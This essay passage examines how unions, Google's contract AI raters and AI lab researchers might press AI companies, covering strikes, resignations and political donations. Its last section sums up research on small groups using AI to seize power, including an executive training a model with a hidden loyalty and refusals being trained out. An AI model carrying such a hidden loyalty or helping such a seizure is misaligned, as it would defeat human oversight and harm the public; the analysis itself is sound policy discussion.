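### Google's raters

In 2025, GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, employed about 1,400 people in the United States to rate and correct Google's AI. General raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", many of whom had advanced degrees, earned $20 or more.

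On 21 January 2025 Ricardo Levario, a super rater, and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union used GlobalLogic's chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned their use during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic dismissed him within about four hours of replying to the complaint. Union membership then tripled. The company also dismissed Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting with other union members, and a third worker, who had warned colleagues that they might lose the right to join a union if they took on management duties.

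The crackdown may have made the raters' work worse too. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic told some of them not to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy.

Levario and Bailey complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which then had too few members to decide cases. It can now decide them again, but under Republican leadership it may reconsider several rulings that favoured workers, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. Google said the raters were Hitachi's employees, not Alphabet's. The Board had ruled in January 2025 that Google jointly employed a different group of contractors. That ruling might have helped the raters, but a court nullified it in April.

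Even if the raters at GlobalLogic won a union and a contract, staff at each of Google's other AI contractors would probably have to win their own. Google could also stop using GlobalLogic, which would put the raters' jobs at risk. In 2023, during a union drive on a team that Accenture employed to work for Google, Accenture announced cuts that would reduce the team's American jobs from about 130 to about 40. A member of the team told Fortune (2023) that they had been instructed to train their replacements in India and the Philippines.

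Protest has worked better on pay. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, describes a raise for raters that followed a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union. Google could afford to pay them a little more without giving them any say over its models.

### What union federations ask for

Union federations are much harder for a lab to get rid of. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, had 60 unions and 12.5 million members in early 2024, according to SHRM's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*. The Service Employees International Union has since joined, adding about two million more. The federations have published detailed positions on AI, mostly about its use at work.

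| Federation | Main requests | Closest request to controlling the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO, principles from 2025 | Stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright protection, training | A voice for workers in AI research and development |
| TUC (Britain), draft bill from 2024 | Consultation with unions on high-risk AI, human review of decisions about staff | None |
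| UNI Global Union, principles from 2017 | Transparent systems, human control, shared economic gains | A ban on an AI arms race |

In spring 2026, 40 organisations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter, which warns about discrimination, surveillance and lost livelihoods. The signatories asked for national minimum standards that states can exceed. They included the AFL-CIO, a teachers' union and the western branch of the Writers Guild, which had already won AI rules from the Hollywood studios.

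The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, signed the letter after it went to Congress. The letter does not mention those risks, just as *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention jobs.

### The deal with Microsoft

The AFL-CIO has also tried to influence AI by working with a company that builds it. In December 2023 it formed a partnership with Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft (2023) listed three goals: telling unions about trends in AI, using workers' expertise in developing it, and shaping public policy on skills. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when AFL-CIO unions tried to organise its staff, according to the NYC Central Labor Council's *AFL-CIO and Microsoft Announce New Tech-Labor Partnership on AI*.

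Employer neutrality towards union drives has had the clearest results, though these came mostly from an earlier agreement. In 2022 Microsoft promised the Communications Workers of America that it would not resist union drives at Activision, a games company it was buying, and later extended the promise to its ZeniMax studios. Several thousand of Microsoft's games staff have since unionised. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* reports that the ZeniMax union also won six principles on the use of AI. The company has to notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and bargain over the effects if asked.

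Cases in which the partnership changed an AI model are harder to find. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, describes forums and summits where workers can inform Microsoft's AI development, but Microsoft does not have to follow their advice. Microsoft probably gained from the deal too, which the association thought might help the company avoid trouble with unions as it expanded in AI.

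Partnerships like this can also make a union less independent. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO member, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union still signed the 2026 letter, which accused the Trump administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs". But a union that relies on labs to fund a popular programme risks losing that money if it opposes them.

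### Whom do unions represent?

In 2024, 9.9% of American employees belonged to a union. The rate was about 32% in the public sector, 6% in the private sector and 3.7% in computer and mathematical jobs. Unions therefore have many members who teach, nurse or drive buses, and few in the private offices where AI may replace people soonest. Members elect leaders mainly to improve pay and conditions, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI.

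Unions can still defend people who aren't members. When a coalition of more than 90 groups published a rival to President Trump's AI plan in July 2025, the president of National Nurses United objected to the use of patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI, according to the AI Now Institute. Nurses would benefit from a rule that kept them at the bedside, but so would many patients. On jobs, unions' priorities also seem closer to the public's than AI researchers' priorities are.

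Unions' interests differ on data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, has welcomed them because they provide work for electricians, pipefitters and labourers. The July 2025 coalition included the Service Employees, the American Federation of Teachers and a Memphis group that blames data centres for damaging the local environment. No building-trades union signed the 2026 letter to Congress in its own name.

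If a government tried to slow AI by limiting the construction of large computing centres, this division would force the AFL-CIO to choose between members who feared what AI might do and members who wanted to build the centres. Supporting safety tests would be much easier, because they wouldn't take work away from electricians.

### Unions and the frontier safety bills

California's two main bills on catastrophic risk give some evidence of how unions behave when their members' jobs are not at stake. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on requiring labs to publish and follow safety plans.

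Advocacy groups, not unions, sponsored both bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a different bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk.

Unions may have helped frontier safety more by defending states' right to regulate AI. In 2025 the AI industry asked Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and unions were among the many groups that objected. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July. The unions were mainly protecting rules about work, but a ban could also have stopped SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, from taking effect.

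The best argument for giving unions a larger role is that few other public groups could oversee AI labs. A union has members in almost every legislator's district, a steady income from dues, and lawyers who are used to fighting large companies. Many organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk have small staffs and rely on a few rich donors. A large union already has the organisation that Ayres and Braithwaite thought worker oversight needs, and it could hire experts.

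It would need a reason to hire them. Union leaders may lose the next election if they ignore falling wages, but probably not if they ignore a worrying test of a model's ability to design a virus. The unions' alliance with groups such as the Future of Life Institute could help, because those groups can supply the technical knowledge and keep raising catastrophic risk with the unions. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's contestable guardianship, such a group could also take the third seat from unions that neglected that risk.

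## How much power do lab employees have, and will it last?

A few people inside a lab may have more power over it than union federations with millions of members. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a dozen top researchers could make their lab negotiate by threatening to leave, without legal help. The idea matters most in the United States, where labour law excludes many senior researchers and does not require labs to bargain over military contracts or releases. Researchers can threaten to resign over any issue, without holding a ballot.

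Whether a threat to quit works depends on how much the departures would cost the lab. To use invented figures, suppose a lab has a $200 million military contract, and a dozen researchers threaten to leave unless the lab ends it. If losing them would delay the next model by two months, at $1 billion a month, the lab would lose $2 billion, so it should give in if it sees more than a one in ten chance that they would leave. If it could replace them quickly enough to limit the delay to three days, losing them would cost about $100 million, and the lab should keep the contract even if it was certain they would leave. Whatever the actual figures, the threat works only if the researchers are hard to replace.

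### Who is scarce, and can they act together?

Some lab employees clearly have power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the best researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Many of these researchers can also criticise their industry freely online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Google DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company has had no layoffs in years because managers worry so much about losing staff.

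The employees who object are not always the hardest to replace, though. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic thanked him and told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety. A lab may find it easier to lose someone who studies a model's dangers than someone who knows how to train the next model. If so, the researchers with the most leverage are often those doing the most to speed up AI.

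A dozen researchers can at least meet in one room, unlike the thousand people in a company-wide ballot. But because they are scarce, the lab also has a reason to buy them off one by one. A company that can pay one researcher $100 million could break up a group of 12 with generous offers to three or four of them. Those who hold out may give up unvested shares. Alex Turner's attempt to recruit Jeff Dean to oppose Google's Pentagon deal is the closest thing to a test of pressure from such a small group, but it never led to a threat to leave.

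Lab employees can credibly threaten to quit because rivals would certainly hire them. In 2023, when OpenAI's staff forced their board to take back Sam Altman, Microsoft's offer of a job to anyone who left "forced the board's hand", according to Fortune. But a rival's offer helps only if the rival behaves better on the disputed issue. A DeepMind researcher who objected to the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 could have gone to Anthropic, which had refused them. A researcher who thinks every lab is moving too fast has no such option, because changing employers would only move their work to another lab.

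### What staff pressure has changed at OpenAI

A dispute over political donations is recent evidence that scarce staff can change a lab's policy without leaving. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about it at a tense meeting in May 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. Brockman later dropped a plan to give another $25 million, which Lovely (2026) credits to the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

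Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

OpenAI attributes its policy to how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the labs gave Curi a third explanation, that executives saw a political backlash coming and decided to shape the rules instead of fighting them. All three could be true. OpenAI may also be closer to the fund than its post suggested, since Transformer found that one of the fund's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". OpenAI did not lose a product or a customer through any of these concessions, and within days of Brockman's retreat it dismissed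 three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Would a research strike hurt?

Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that the labs could not withstand a strike, because their systems "need continuous maintenance". But the research strike that DeepMind staff have discussed would stop only work on improving models, so Google would keep running Gemini and charging for it.

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to organise tech companies and wrote *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026), doubt that tech workers can copy the factory strike. When assembly workers walk out, production stops. But much of a tech company's staff works on future products, so "withholding labor won't hurt present profits", as Tan points out in the interview *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026). Staff who maintain existing systems may also have less power than they hope. The New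 York Times's technology workers held a well-supported strike on the day of a presidential election, and nothing major broke.

AI labs may be more exposed to a strike than a newspaper is, because investors value them largely for models they have not built yet. Six weeks without progress could matter a great deal to a lab if its rivals kept working. A strike at one lab would therefore threaten that lab more than an industry-wide strike, in which no lab would fall behind the others. Staff who want to end one company's military contract would prefer to strike there alone, while staff who want to slow AI down would prefer an industry-wide strike. But managers might need weeks to notice the effects of a research strike, since good researchers often have little to show for a month's work.

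Tan and Redwine advise fighting over specific grievances well before a union ballot, to find out where workers have leverage. They expect leverage to differ from team to team. At a lab, the people who keep a training run going might have more immediate power than a famous scientist whose idea will take two years to produce results.

### Should safety-minded staff quit or stay?

Many employees who fear what their lab is building wonder whether they should work there. In autumn 2026, Alexander's post *Against SURA* started a long dispute about this question on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that staff who fear AI should leave the labs and warn the public, whatever rival labs do next.

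Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander would most like governments and companies to agree on a pause together. But Alexander thinks this probably won't happen. His fallback is for the more careful labs to get ahead, pause among themselves when the danger becomes acute, and spend their lead on making AI safe. Employees who quit those labs shrink that lead. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares quitting to deserting the Ukrainian army, which he would not ask good people to do even though he hates war.

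Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that a job one person leaves empty will go to someone equally talented who cares less about catastrophe and will work on whatever helps release the current model. Halberstadt advises people who take these jobs to announce in advance what would make them resign and, if that happens, to resign alongside colleagues if they can. A commenter replied that safety posts at the labs sometimes stay empty or go to weaker candidates, and that if replacements were just as good, safety-minded people could do more at outside evaluators, which are short of staff.

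Those who favour quitting object to the plan of winning the race in order to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan would fail if everyone followed it, because each lab and each country can believe it is the responsible one, and they would all speed up. Pace replaces the Ukrainian army in Alexander's analogy with a militia that plans to overthrow the government before a drug cartel can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thinks the government should arrest both the militia and the cartel.

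Employees could also press for a unilateral pause without resigning. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and start again if no other lab follows, so it would not have to give up the race for good. Irving concedes that promises of such a pause are hard to get, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

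Most of the evidence on whether departures change anything concerns Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. His posts drew 169 million views within days, about 28 times as many as an earlier safety resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention, fed by lab chief executives who called for a slowdown. Timing helped, because people had issued such warnings for years to little effect, but the attack on Hugging Face and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since made the public readier to listen, as Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*.

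It is harder to find evidence that Coxon changed what labs did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which the company would keep building. OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training, partly because researchers were increasingly concerned, but Nolan was already reporting this the day after Coxon left. By then OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model. Liguori's departure is more likely to have had a direct effect. Google is reconsidering its lifelong ban on criticism, and organisers told Steinhorn that managers have since been "timid" about opposing the union. Quitting seems to work best for publicising a problem, but people still inside the company then have to turn that attention into a decision. The two sides of the LessWrong dispute may therefore depend on each other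 more than they admit.

### A weaker labour market

Tan and Redwine date the decline of tech workers' power to 2022. According to the introduction to Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an engineer who disliked a job before then could find another within weeks, so companies offered perks, freedom and at least the appearance of progressive values. Then interest rates rose and companies became less willing to spend on staff. Tan also believes that executives used layoffs to regain control, and notes that they cut AI ethics and content moderation teams. Cost-cutting could explain some of those cuts, since such teams bring in little revenue. Redwine says organising reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025 and has since revived, mostly around AI.

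The change helps explain why about a thousand signatures failed to persuade Google in 2026, eight years after four thousand had succeeded. The change did not affect the most sought-after AI researchers, whose pay kept rising. The power that ordinary engineers once had through their numbers now belongs mainly to this small group.

### When AI can do the work

AI already writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. DeepMind's organisers want to unionise before the company can say that researchers, too, are replaceable. That claim could weaken the researchers even if it were false, because managers might believe it and refuse to give in to a strike threat, or researchers might suspect it was true and be afraid to strike.

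Workers' ability to refuse matters for more than bargaining. In a 2025 paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always depended on people who could refuse orders. A dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and is powerless if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would end that dependence, and their makers could train them to obey one person.

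The same reasoning applies inside a lab. Today, an executive who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty to himself would need engineers to train it and others to test it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. If AI did the training and testing, he might not need any of them. AI workers could in principle refuse too, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train them to reject such orders. But a developer that trains a refusal into a model can also train it out, so someone else has to check the model. In *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects AI systems to find it harder than human staff do to build leverage, even once they matter as much to the company.

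Automation could make the last human experts more powerful for a while. In a lab of 500 equally productive researchers, one who stops work cuts output by 0.2%. If AI takes over everything except choosing experiments and checking results, and ten people do those tasks, one of them might hold up a tenth of a much larger output. Their power would grow until AI could do their jobs too, and then collapse.

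Ten researchers are a much weaker check on wrongdoing than 500. Suppose each researcher has a 2% chance of being willing to expose a serious abuse, independently of the others. Somebody among the 500 would almost certainly be willing, but the chance that anyone among the ten would be is about 18%, and lower still if an executive picks them for their loyalty.

Nobody knows how long researchers will keep their leverage, and unions work slowly, as the Apple shop staff in Cambridge found. Researchers who could win a concession now would do better to seek one that will still bind the lab when it no longer needs them, such as a contract that an arbitrator can enforce or a right for outside auditors to see test results. Google's weapons pledge shows that a promise means little once the people who won it have lost their leverage. Researchers could also bargain over automation, for example by asking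 for a rule that several named people from different teams must approve each major training run. Managers would call this job protection, and it partly would be, like the Hollywood writers' rule that AI cannot be a writer.
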